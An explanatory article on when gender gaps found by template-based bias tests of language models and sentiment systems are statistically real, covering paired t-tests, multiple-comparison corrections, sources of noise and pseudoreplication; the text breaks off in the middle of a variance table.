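# When is a gender gap in template tests real? Paired tests and multiple comparisons across many templates

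## What is a template test, and how does a paired t-test judge its result?

A template test checks whether a language model, or any other program that scores text, treats women and men differently. A researcher writes a template, which is a sentence with blanks, such as "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION WORD]". The researcher fills the first blank once with a female word and once with a male word, keeps everything else the same, and runs the program on both sentences. "My sister feels angry" and "My brother feels angry" describe the same emotion, so a program that rates the intensity of anger should give them the same score. Matched fillers such as "my sister" and "my brother" form a person pair. The gap, as used below, is the program's score for the female sentence minus its score for the matching male sentence, so a positive gap means that the female sentence scored higher.

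A gap in one sentence is weak evidence of a consistent gender difference, because a program may rate "my sister" above "my brother" in one sentence and below it in the next. A test with a few hundred sentences usually produces gaps in both directions. To tell a consistent difference from random variation around zero, researchers often use the paired t-test, which checks whether the mean of the paired differences is zero, given their spread and number.

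### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 short English sentences for testing programs that rate the emotion in a text. The sentences come from eleven templates. Seven have a blank for an emotion word, such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD]" and "The conversation with [PERSON] was [EMOTION WORD]". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw [PERSON] in the market" and "[PERSON] has two children".

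The person blank takes sixty fillers. Twenty are noun phrases or pronouns in ten pairs, such as she and he, my daughter and my son, or my wife and my husband. The other forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The emotion blank takes twenty words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Four of the seven emotional templates use words for a state of mind ("annoyed", "furious") and three use words for a situation ("annoying", "outrageous"). Each emotional template yields 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences and each of the four neutral templates yields 60, for a total of 7 × 1,200 + 4 × 60 = 8,640.

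There are far fewer pairs than half the number of sentences because first names have no obvious partners. "My aunt" pairs with "my uncle", but nothing makes Amanda the counterpart of Adam rather than of Jerome. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged a system's scores over all the female names in each sentence, did the same for the male names, and treated the two averages as one pair. With the ten noun-phrase pairs, that gives eleven pairs for each combination of template and emotion word. The names fill two thirds of the sentences but supply only one of these eleven pairs. Seven emotional templates with twenty words each make 140 combinations, and the neutral templates add four more, so each system has 11 × 144 = 1,584 pairs. Each emotional template contributes 220 of these, and each neutral template contributes 11.

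Researchers still use the corpus and its design. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists it among the benchmarks for bias in sentiment analysis. *EuroGEST* (2025) uses masculine and feminine templates in 30 languages. Seven of these languages have no gendered pronouns or do not use them in such sentences, so only templates with gendered nouns work there. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, uses a whole patient description as its template. It changes the patient's gender and first name and keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history and medication the same.

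All these designs need two versions that differ in gender and in nothing else that matters, which is harder than it looks. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 descriptions unpaired because a swap would have produced a medically implausible patient, such as a pregnant man. It also tested versions that changed only the gender and others that changed only the name, since a new name can change a score for reasons unrelated to gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad dealt with the same problem more easily by averaging over many names, so that the effects of individual names partly cancel out.

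### The vocabulary of a significance test

Suppose a system's 1,584 gaps average 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a system with no general lean would rarely average exactly zero, because individual words raise or lower its scores. A significance test compares the average gap with how much the gaps vary.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the mean gap is zero in some stated population. Together with further assumptions about how the data arose, the null hypothesis implies how large an average gap chance alone would tend to produce. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the p-value depends on those other assumptions too. A tiny p-value indicates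 that the data fit poorly with all the assumptions taken together. It does not identify which one is wrong, which may be the null hypothesis or something the researcher never thought to question.

The researcher chooses a significance level, usually 0.05, before looking at the data. If the p-value falls below that level, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the gap significant. A false positive occurs when a test finds a significant gap even though the null hypothesis is true. At a level of 0.05, this happens in about one in twenty tests of true null hypotheses, provided the test's assumptions hold. A test can also miss a real gap. Its power is the probability that it detects a real gap of a given size. Power increases with the size of the gap and the number of pairs, and decreases as the gaps vary more from pair to pair.

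Many reports of bias tests misinterpret p-values and significance levels. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of being true. Nor does the 0.05 level mean that any particular significant gap has a 5 per cent chance of being a false positive. That chance depends on how many of the tested null hypotheses are true. If a researcher tests only systems without any gap, every significant result is a false positive, whatever the level.

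Training does not reliably prevent such errors. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found these errors in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology. They attribute part of the confusion to the merging of two theories. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to measure the evidence in one experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule that would limit errors over many repetitions, and the significance level belongs to their theory. The difference matters for template tests because one study may apply the rule dozens or hundreds of times.

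### The calculation by hand

The paired t-test first reduces each pair to its gap and then forgets the two original scores. Its formula, as NIST's *T TEST*, a manual page from the US standards agency, sets it out, is

t = mean gap / (s / √n)

where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how far they typically lie from their own mean. The quantity s / √n is the standard error of the mean, which estimates how far an average of n gaps tends to stray from the population's true mean. So t is the observed mean gap counted in standard errors. A t near zero is what the null hypothesis predicts, and a large t in either direction counts against it.

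In this made-up example, a system rates the intensity of anger from 0 to 1 in six pairs of sentences, all from the template "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION WORD]".

| Person pair and emotion word | Female score | Male score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| my sister / my brother, annoyed | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| my aunt / my uncle, irritated | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| this woman / this man, angry | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
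| my daughter / my son, furious | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| my mother / my father, enraged | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| my wife / my husband, glad | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

The six gaps add up to 0.12, so their mean is 0.02. Their distances from that mean are 0, 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03. The squared distances sum to 0.0016. Dividing by n − 1 = 5 gives a variance of 0.00032, and its square root, 0.0179, is the standard deviation. The standard error is 0.0179 / √6 = 0.0073, and t = 0.02 / 0.0073 = 2.74.

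The p-value for t comes from the t distribution with n − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of spread. With so few, the distribution has fat tails, because six gaps give a poor estimate of the spread. At the 0.05 level, the cut-off is 2.57 in either direction. The t value of 2.74 is just beyond it, with a p-value of 0.041, so the researcher would declare a gap.

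The same example illustrates power, the chance of getting a significant result when a gap is real. If the true mean gap is 0.02, the true standard deviation is 0.0179 and the gaps follow a normal distribution, a researcher who draws six new pairs has only about a 60 per cent chance of a significant result. A non-significant result from six pairs is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap. With twelve pairs, the chance of a significant result rises above 90 per cent.

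### What pairing gains

Suppose the researcher no longer knows which female sentence matches which male sentence, and has only two groups of six constructed scores. The means are 0.545 and 0.525, so the difference is still 0.02. An unpaired t-test compares this difference with the spread of scores within each group, which is large because "enraged" is an angrier word than "glad". The variances are 0.0633 for the female scores and 0.0564 for the male scores, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.0633 + 0.0564) / 6) = 0.141, about nineteen times the paired one. This gives t = 0.14 and a p-value of 0.89, so the gap that was significant in the paired test is not significant in the unpaired one.

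Pairing works because most of the variation in the scores comes from what the two members of a pair share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a similar problem, comparing two language models on the same exam questions. The variance of a mean difference is (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / n, where the covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. An unpaired test leaves out the covariance term. The same formula applies to two genders and a common set of sentences. In the constructed example the covariance is 0.0597, so the numerator is 0.0633 + 0.0564 − 0.1194, which is close to zero. The correlation between the female and male scores is 0.999.

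The correlation is that high only in this example, but scores for two sentences that differ by a single word should still be highly correlated. Scores from two different models are less correlated, because a question that is hard for one may be easier for the other, so pairing helps less. Miller gives an example in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is 1/6 divided by n without pairing and 1/12 divided by n with it, so pairing cuts the variance by half (the paper prints a third, an arithmetic slip). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports a similar gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 6 to 4 percentage points. Wang explains the gain by comparison with school exams. If one student scores 50 per cent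 and another 60 per cent, the gap is better evidence of a difference in ability when both sat the same exam, because exams from different years may differ in difficulty.

Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom, which slightly raises the cut-off for significance. On the constructed data, the paired test has five degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 2.57, while the unpaired test has ten and a cut-off of 2.23. If the two scores in a pair were unrelated, pairing would raise the cut-off without any benefit, but this hardly ever happens in a template test.

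### One test for each system

Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested systems from a public competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1, in which teams built programs to rate the emotion in tweets. Fifty teams submitted results for one or more of five tasks: the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness, and valence, meaning how positive the writer's state of mind is. Kiritchenko and Mohammad count each of the 219 submissions as a system, so one team could account for five. The organisers also asked every team to run its program on a second test set without telling them its origin. They revealed only after the competition that this set tested for bias, so no team could have tuned its program to pass.

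For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran one paired t-test for gender over all 1,584 pairs, pooling the eleven templates, and another for race on 144 pairs of averages over African American and European American names. Two tests for each of 219 submissions make 438, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A gap counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.00011. The constructed example above, with its p-value of 0.041, would have been far from significant.

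Most submissions showed a significant gender gap even so.

| Task | Submissions | Female sentences higher | Male sentences higher | No significant gap | Share with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 | 74% |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 | 76% |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 73% |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 74% |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 86% |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad summarize this as 75 to 86 per cent of submissions, rounding the figure for the four emotion tasks to about three quarters. The direction varied with the task. On anger, joy and valence, more submissions gave the higher scores to sentences about women. On fear, more gave them to sentences about men, and on sadness the two groups were nearly equal. Kiritchenko and Mohammad link this pattern to common stereotypes, such as the belief that women are more emotional. Part of the gap may come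 from the competition's training data, because their baseline program, which learned only from single words in the training tweets, also showed a small gender gap.

They describe these submissions as "consistently" scoring one gender higher, but that word is too strong, because a paired t-test only tests the mean gap. In the submissions that rated women's anger significantly higher, many individual pairs went the other way, by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.019 for pairs in the majority direction. The mean gaps passed a strict significance threshold, but they were small.

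Kiritchenko and Mohammad found a significant gap in 167 of 219 submissions on the full corpus, but in only 29 when they repeated the analysis on the four neutral templates alone. The gaps tended to be larger on average in the neutral sentences, so the drop is mostly due to lower statistical power. The neutral templates supply only 44 pairs, and to pass a threshold of 0.05/438 with that many, the mean gap has to reach about 0.64 of the gaps' standard deviation. With the full corpus's 1,584 pairs, a tenth of the standard deviation is enough.

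The 75 to 86 per cent figure is historical and does not carry over to present-day language models. Many of the programs behind it combined neural networks or older learning methods with hand-built lexicons of emotional words, and the teams trained them on tweets for a single task. Audits of present-day models have had mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several that swap names in otherwise identical prompts. One used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found that the models favoured White female-sounding names. In another, Vohra and Ravikiran chose 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

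### One pooled test or one for each template

The 2018 verdicts apply to whole systems. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) ran a separate paired t-test on each of the corpus's seven emotional templates. They had no access to the 2018 submissions and used the scores of one model they had trained themselves. The formula is the same as in the pooled test, but the null hypothesis now concerns the mean gap within one template instead of the mean gap over the whole mixture of templates.

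Either separate tests or a pooled test can detect a gap that the other misses. As a constructed example, suppose a system's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05 within every template, with 220 gaps in each. If the mean gap is 0.02 in one template and −0.02 in another, separate tests detect clear gaps, with t = 5.9 and t = −5.9, while a pooled test of the two templates gives t = 0. If instead the mean gap is 0.004 in all seven emotional templates, each separate test gives t = 1.2, which is not significant, while the pooled test on 1,540 gaps gives t = 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.002.

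The pooled test also weights the templates unequally, as a by-product of their design. Each emotional template makes up 14 per cent of the 1,584 pairs and each neutral template less than 1 per cent, because the neutral ones have no blank for an emotion word. A system could treat women and men quite differently in "[PERSON] has two children" and the pooled mean would barely move. Testing each template separately would give each its own result, but the 219 submissions of 2018 would then have needed 2,409 gender tests, eleven per submission, instead of 219.

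## What does "real" mean when a model always gives the same score to the same sentence?

Most trained classifiers give the same sentence the same score every time. With such a classifier, rescoring the six constructed pairs above would give the same mean gap of 0.02. That gap is exact for those six pairs, and even a gap of 0.0001 would be exact. The t-test's standard error of 0.0073 for the 0.02 gap must therefore reflect uncertainty about sentences the researcher did not test.

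A formula from survey sampling makes this visible. When a researcher draws n pairs at random from a list of N, the standard error of the mean gap is

(s / √n) × √(1 − n/N)

If the six pairs came from a list of twelve, the standard error would fall from 0.0073 to 0.0052. If they were the whole list, the standard error would be zero and there would be nothing to test. The usual t-test leaves out this finite population correction, which amounts to assuming that the sentences are a tiny part of a much larger population. The researcher has to decide which population the sentences represent.

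### Candidate populations

| Population | Variation that must enter the standard error | What a significant gap supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sentences tested, with a deterministic scorer | None | No test is needed, because the mean gap is exact |
| Other person pairs and emotion words in the same template | Differences in the gap between pairs and between words | The program tends to score one gender higher in this template |
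| Other templates | Differences in the mean gap between templates | The program tends to score one gender higher in sentences of this kind |
| Repeated answers to the same sentences | Differences between one answer and the next | The gap would remain if the researcher asked again |
| Other training runs | Differences between models trained in the same way | This way of training tends to produce the gap |
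| Other scorers | Differences in the gap between scorers | The gap does not depend on the choice of scorer |

Many claims involve several rows at once. For example, a claim about new words in new templates has to account for variation between words and between templates. The 2018 test treated all 1,584 pairs as independent draws, although many shared a template and an emotion word.

### Data noise and prediction noise

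Wang divides the variation in a model's test results into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The two variances add up to the total. Applied to a template test with n pairs and K answers to each sentence, the standard error of the mean gap is

√((data variance + prediction variance / K) / n)

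A deterministic scorer has no prediction noise, but the data noise remains. In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. B is better on these 100 questions. But A's number of correct answers would vary across random sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is poor evidence that B would win on a new set.

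The same gap can therefore be significant for the pairs tested but not for the population of similar pairs. Suppose a chat model rates 100 pairs of sentences nine times each, with a mean gap (female minus male) of 0.008. The standard deviation is 0.04 for the data noise and 0.06 for the prediction noise. For the 100 pairs themselves, only the prediction noise counts, so the standard error is √(0.0036 / 9 / 100) = 0.002 and t = 4. For the population of similar pairs, the standard error is √((0.0016 + 0.0004) / 100) = 0.0045 and t = 1.8, which is not significant. Reducing this second standard error below 0.004 requires more pairs, not just more repeats.

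Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make the same distinction for exam-style tests. They call performance on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy and performance on all similar questions generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, generalized accuracy needs wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula s / √n is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Wang thinks the fixed list is rarely the right target, except in cases like a driving test whose questions are all published in advance. A gender audit is seldom like that, since few people care how a model scores "My aunt feels irritated" for its own sake.

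Which kind of noise is larger depends on the settings. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 but not at 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. All these measurements concern correct and incorrect answers, so the balance could be different for gender gaps.

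A temperature of zero makes a chat model choose the most likely word at each step, which should make its output deterministic but often doesn't. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. Temperature zero can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a model rates a sentence about a woman 4 with probability 0.51 and 3 otherwise, and rates the matching sentence about a man 4 with probability 0.49 and 3 otherwise. The gap is always one point at temperature zero, but it averages 0.02 when answers are sampled according to these probabilities.

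### When every answer is the same

In some studies the only variation comes from the model's repeated answers, so a t-test can't be computed if those answers never vary. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered each question on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), normally 50 times. Repeated answers about a woman don't pair naturally with repeated answers about a man, so Bolzoni and Capraro used unpaired t-tests. The gaps below are the mean rating for a woman minus the mean rating for a man. A negative gap means that the model found violence against a man more acceptable.

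| Model and question | Woman | Man | Gap | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, abuse | 1.00 | 7.00 | −6.00 | undefined |
| Mistral Small 4, abuse | 4.12 | 4.78 | −0.66 | p = 0.125 |
| Claude Fable 5, torture | 5.00 | 5.10 | −0.10 | p = 0.022 |
| Llama 4 Scout, abuse | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined |

Qwen3.6 produced the largest gap the scale allows, but its t statistic is undefined because the formula divides −6 by a standard error of zero. For Llama 4 Scout, which gave the same answer to all four questions, the formula divides zero by zero. Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek V4-Flash were equally constant. A script that treats undefined results as "not significant" would count Qwen3.6 among the models without a gap. Bolzoni and Capraro reported the means for the undefined cases instead. Among the models whose answers did vary, a gap of a tenth of a point was significant for Claude Fable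 5, whose answers hardly varied, while a gap more than six times as large was not significant for Mistral Small 4, whose answers varied a lot.

Bolzoni and Capraro also ran a rank-sum test, which compares the order of the answers. For Qwen3.6 on abuse it gave z = −9.95 and a p-value below 0.001. This z reflects only the number of repeats. When two equally large groups do not overlap and all the answers within each group are identical, the size of z is √(N − 1), where N is the total number of answers, and √99 is 9.95. With 500 answers to each question it would have been 31.6, but the extra answers would have shown nothing about any other wording. Fifty identical answers do show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model would answer differently less than about 6 per cent of the time. Bolzoni and Capraro tested one language and one scenario, and they point out that the models might behave differently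 in others.

In the same study's other experiment, the models read 20 phrases with a feminine stereotype and 20 with a masculine one, such as a child's sentence about a doll or a Superman figure, and named a likely writer. Each model answered ten times per phrase. Bolzoni and Capraro averaged the ten answers for each phrase and compared the averages between the two groups, so the standard error reflected differences between phrases. Five of the ten models showed a significant asymmetry, two in one direction and three in the other. Because the test used many phrases, its results support a claim about similar phrases, which the 50 repeats of one question cannot do.

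A paired t-test on a template fails in the same way if all the gaps are equal, which happens easily when a model gives whole-number ratings. If every gap is exactly one point, t is undefined even though the gaps are perfectly consistent.

### Other training runs

Developers start training from random numbers and feed in the training text in random order, so the same training procedure can produce models with different gender gaps. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, varying only these two random elements. They used each copy to build programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested the programs on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between a program's gender lean for each occupation and the occupation's gender balance in the United States.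 The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the copy, while accuracy barely changed.

Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of reducing the bias with training text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The first used this text only for extra training at the end, and the second used it from the start. The average correlation was 0.256 with the first and 0.192 with the second. To test the difference, they repeatedly resampled their models and occupations with replacement and counted how often the difference changed sign. The p-value depended on what they resampled.

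| Source of variation in the test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The second method looks clearly better on these 60 occupations, but the evidence that it is better across other occupations and other training runs is weak.

Wang found that pairs of models differing only in their random training seed showed significant differences more often than chance would predict on one set of questions, and less often on another. An auditor studying one deployed model can ignore this variation between training runs. But a researcher who claims that a training method causes or removes a gender gap needs to account for it, and it can't be estimated from a single model of each kind.

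### Other scorers

When a chat model writes free text, researchers often use a second model to score it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models judge the same medical answers. The answers recommended a doctor's visit significantly more often when the patient's question lacked detail according to one judge's scores, and significantly less often according to another's. Agreement between judges averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.118, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The contradiction concerned writing style, and the same treatment recommendations did not differ significantly by the patient's gender or race.

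Messing estimated how much standard errors understate uncertainty when they ignore the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. In two applications, safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety ratings, the terms involving the judge accounted for 73 per cent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 per cent. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the variation between judges and prompts stayed the same.

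These figures would probably be smaller for a gender gap. More than half of the judge-related variance came from some judges being stricter than others overall. A judge who is equally strict about both sentences in a pair doesn't change the difference between them, so only judges who treat the two genders differently affect the mean gap. The point about sample size still applies to templates. Adding hundreds of words to the same seven templates gives a precise mean for those seven, but still only seven observations of how templates differ.

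### Templates are not a random sample

These standard errors face a more basic objection. A p-value is a probability, so it requires a chance process, but researchers write templates that seem suitable instead of drawing them at random. Treating the templates as a random sample from an imagined population is circular if the only thing known about that population is that the templates would be a random sample from it. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012) calls inference from such convenience samples "a risky business" and warns that no statistical technique can replace knowledge of how the data arose.

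Sterba (2009) distinguishes two frameworks that answer this objection differently. In the design-based framework, which goes back to Neyman, the researcher draws a random sample from a finite population, and the random draw justifies the inference. This is feasible for the words in a template test, because a researcher can list 500 names and 200 emotion words, draw from both lists at random, and generalise to the full lists. It is harder for templates because nobody has a list of all the sentences in which a person feels something, although a researcher could draw real sentences from a large collection of text and swap the person in each.

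The model-based framework, which goes back to Fisher, also allows inference from non-random samples. The researcher assumes that the gaps behave like draws from some distribution, and the conclusion depends on that assumption. A significant result then means that the mean gap is unlikely to be zero if new templates vary as the tested ones do. This is useful when the researcher states the population and readers can judge whether the templates resemble it. Seven templates about feelings can reasonably support a claim about similar sentences, but they provide almost no evidence about job references.

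A randomization test does not require a sample. *Parametric and Resampling Statistics*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Vermont, uses the example of comparing political stability in all countries with press censorship and all countries without it. There are no other countries to generalise to, but a researcher can still calculate how often randomly assigned labels would produce a difference that large. In a template test, the researcher swaps the female and male labels within pairs, which reverses the sign of the gap. The six constructed pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, and 6 of them give a mean gap of at least 0.02 in either direction. The p-value is 6/64 = 0.094, compared with 0.041 from the t-test, which also assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution. A small p-value in the randomization test would show that the gaps in these pairs go in one direction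 more consistently than they would under random labels, but this result would not extend to other pairs.

### AgentFairBench and the noise floor

If a model's answers to the same prompt vary, we can check whether the gap between groups is larger than the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is called the noise floor. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentFairBench* that this simple comparison can give badly wrong results.

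Morla and colleagues wrote fictional profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile appeared in six versions, with names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic woman or man. Models decided each case and gave it a score, under instructions that ranged from deciding directly to simulating a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. The data contain 7,909 decisions by four models: Haiku, Sonnet and Fable from Anthropic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. The researchers submitted each prompt two or three times to measure the noise. This was necessary even at temperature zero, where three identical requests to a local model had returned two different decisions.

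In an earlier draft, they had divided the range of the six scores (the highest minus the lowest) by the average difference between two runs. The ratio was about 2.4, and they took it for a substantial disparity. But a range over six numbers is larger than a difference between two even when all the numbers come from the same distribution. The range covers a point x on the scale if at least one score lies below x and at least one above it. If F(x) is the probability that a score falls below x, the probability that k independent scores cover the point is

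1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k

Adding this up over the whole scale gives the expected range. For normally distributed scores, it is 1.128 standard deviations with two scores and 2.534 with six, which is 2.25 times as large. In a constructed example with no disparity and a noise standard deviation of 4 points, two runs would differ by 4.5 points on average and six groups would span 10.1. This artefact accounts for nearly all of the draft's 2.4.

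Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10 per cent of cases at random, two decisions differ 18 per cent of the time, but six decisions include at least one disagreement 47 per cent of the time, or 2.6 times as often. Comparing one female score with one male score needs no correction, because that is also a difference between two numbers. A researcher needs the correction when crossing gender with race or reporting the largest difference among several groups.

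The solution is to calculate the noise floor for the same number of scores as the range it is compared with. One option is to multiply the difference between two runs by 2.25 (the paper mistakenly has "dividing"). Morla and colleagues instead simulated six-score ranges from the variation they had measured between repeated answers, scaled to each profile. Of the 40 combinations of model, domain and instruction, 32 had a ratio above 1 before the correction and 10 had one after it.

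The main analysis covers 34 combinations. In five, the model repeated every score exactly, so the floor was zero and the ratio was undefined, even though the six versions received slightly different scores. In six more, the floor was so close to zero that the ratio meant little, and one ratio reached 17. The other 23 ratios had a median of 0.88, and only two were clearly above 1.

Morla and colleagues also ran a randomization test, in which they shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages were as far apart as the real ones. After they corrected for the 34 tests, four combinations were significant, but neither of the two with a large ratio was among them.

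| Combination | Ratio to noise floor | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, lending, may ask for information | 2.40 | 1.000 |
| Llama, hiring, step-by-step reasoning | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Fable, hiring, simulated debate | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct decision | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Sonnet, hiring, simulated debate | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| Llama, hiring, direct decision | 0.79 | 0.005 |

The two methods disagree because the ratio depends on how far apart the six scores for a profile are, whichever group is on top, while the randomization test depends on whether the same groups score high or low across profiles. If a different group scored 10 points lower in each profile, the ratio would be large but the group averages would be nearly equal. If one group always scored 2 points lower, with 5 points of noise, the ratio would hardly change, but the group's average over 24 profiles would fall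 by about two standard errors. The randomization test is therefore better for judging whether a model consistently treats groups differently. Morla and colleagues also advise discounting the two large ratios because their noise floors are unstable.

The four significant effects are small, with the highest and lowest group averages differing by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Names suggesting White men have the lowest average in all four. The test shows only that the six labels are not interchangeable, and does not identify which group accounts for the difference. Each group had five names, too few to separate the effect of race and gender from that of particular names. The results also do not automatically extend to other job applicants, because Morla and colleagues chose the 24 hiring profiles deliberately and write that such profiles "are not a population".

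## Is a paired t-test valid inside a single template?

Inside one template, a paired t-test can support the modest claim that the program tends to score one gender higher when other person pairs and emotion words fill the same blanks. This claim requires that the two sentences in each pair differ only in gender, that the score gaps are independent, and that their mean is roughly normally distributed. Independence usually fails because researchers build hundreds of sentences from a few dozen words.

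### Correct pairing

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, tested a single template, "[PERSON] is a [PROFESSION]". They filled it with 20 female–male person pairs and 20 professions, which gave 400 sentence pairs. They trained three programs on film reviews to estimate the probability that a text is positive, and ran one paired t-test on each program at a significance level of 0.01/3. All three gaps (female minus male) were significant: 0.035 for a program that counts words, 0.077 for a neural network that reads the words in order, and −0.040 for BERT.

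One of the twenty person pairs was "spinster" and "bachelor", with a mean gap of −0.404 for BERT. Both words describe an unmarried adult, but "spinster" is also unflattering, so the two sentences differ in more than gender. This pair alone contributes −0.020 to BERT's mean gap, about half of the total. Without it, the mean would be −0.021. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi read the pair as evidence that BERT has learned a stereotype about unmarried women. That may be right, but it is a finding about one word. The t-test cannot detect the mismatch because it uses only the gaps.

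### A roughly normal mean

The gaps don't have to follow a normal distribution, because the mean of many independent gaps is close to normal anyway. With few gaps, however, one extreme value can distort the test. In the constructed example with six pairs, the largest gap was 0.04 and t was 2.74. If that gap had been 0.40, the mean would have risen from 0.02 to 0.08, but the standard deviation would have grown about ninefold, so t would have fallen to 1.24 and the result would not have been significant.

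The shape of the distribution would rarely matter with 220 independent gaps. When the gaps come from 11 person pairs, the shape depends largely on those 11 pairs.

### Independent gaps

In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, "my wife" and "my husband" appear with all twenty emotion words. Suppose a program scores "my wife" slightly higher for a reason unrelated to women in general, such as the kind of text the phrase usually appears in. That difference then shows up in twenty gaps, and a t-test treats it as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

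This error, called pseudoreplication, treats related observations as independent and so makes the standard error too small. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates it by testing whether two rats, each measured ten times, come from a population with a mean of 50. A t-test on the 20 measurements gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while a test on the two rats' averages gives 0.287. Further measurements of the same two rats would improve the estimate for them but add nothing about other rats. Lazic found the error in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against the same mistake with language models, such as analysing 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants.

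How much damage this does inside a template depends on how much the gap varies between person pairs and between words. As a constructed example, suppose that each of the 220 gaps (female minus male) arises as

gap = mean + person-pair effect + word effect + residual

The person-pair effect is the same in all 20 gaps of a person pair, and the word effect is the same in all 11 gaps of an emotion word. The residual is drawn anew for each gap. All three are random with mean zero, with standard deviations of 0.02 for the person-pair effect, 0.01 for the word effect and 0.02 for the residual. The true mean gap is zero, so any significant result is a false positive.

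The ordinary t-test uses only the total variance of a single gap, which is 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0009. The standard deviation is therefore 0.03, and dividing by √220 gives a standard error of about 0.0020.

The correct calculation divides each variance by the number of times the researcher actually drew a new value.

| Source of variation | Variance | Independent draws | Contribution to the variance of the mean |
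|---|---|---|---|
| Person pair | 0.0004 | 11 | 0.0000364 |
| Emotion word | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.0000050 |
| Residual | 0.0004 | 220 | 0.0000018 |
| Total | | | 0.0000432 |

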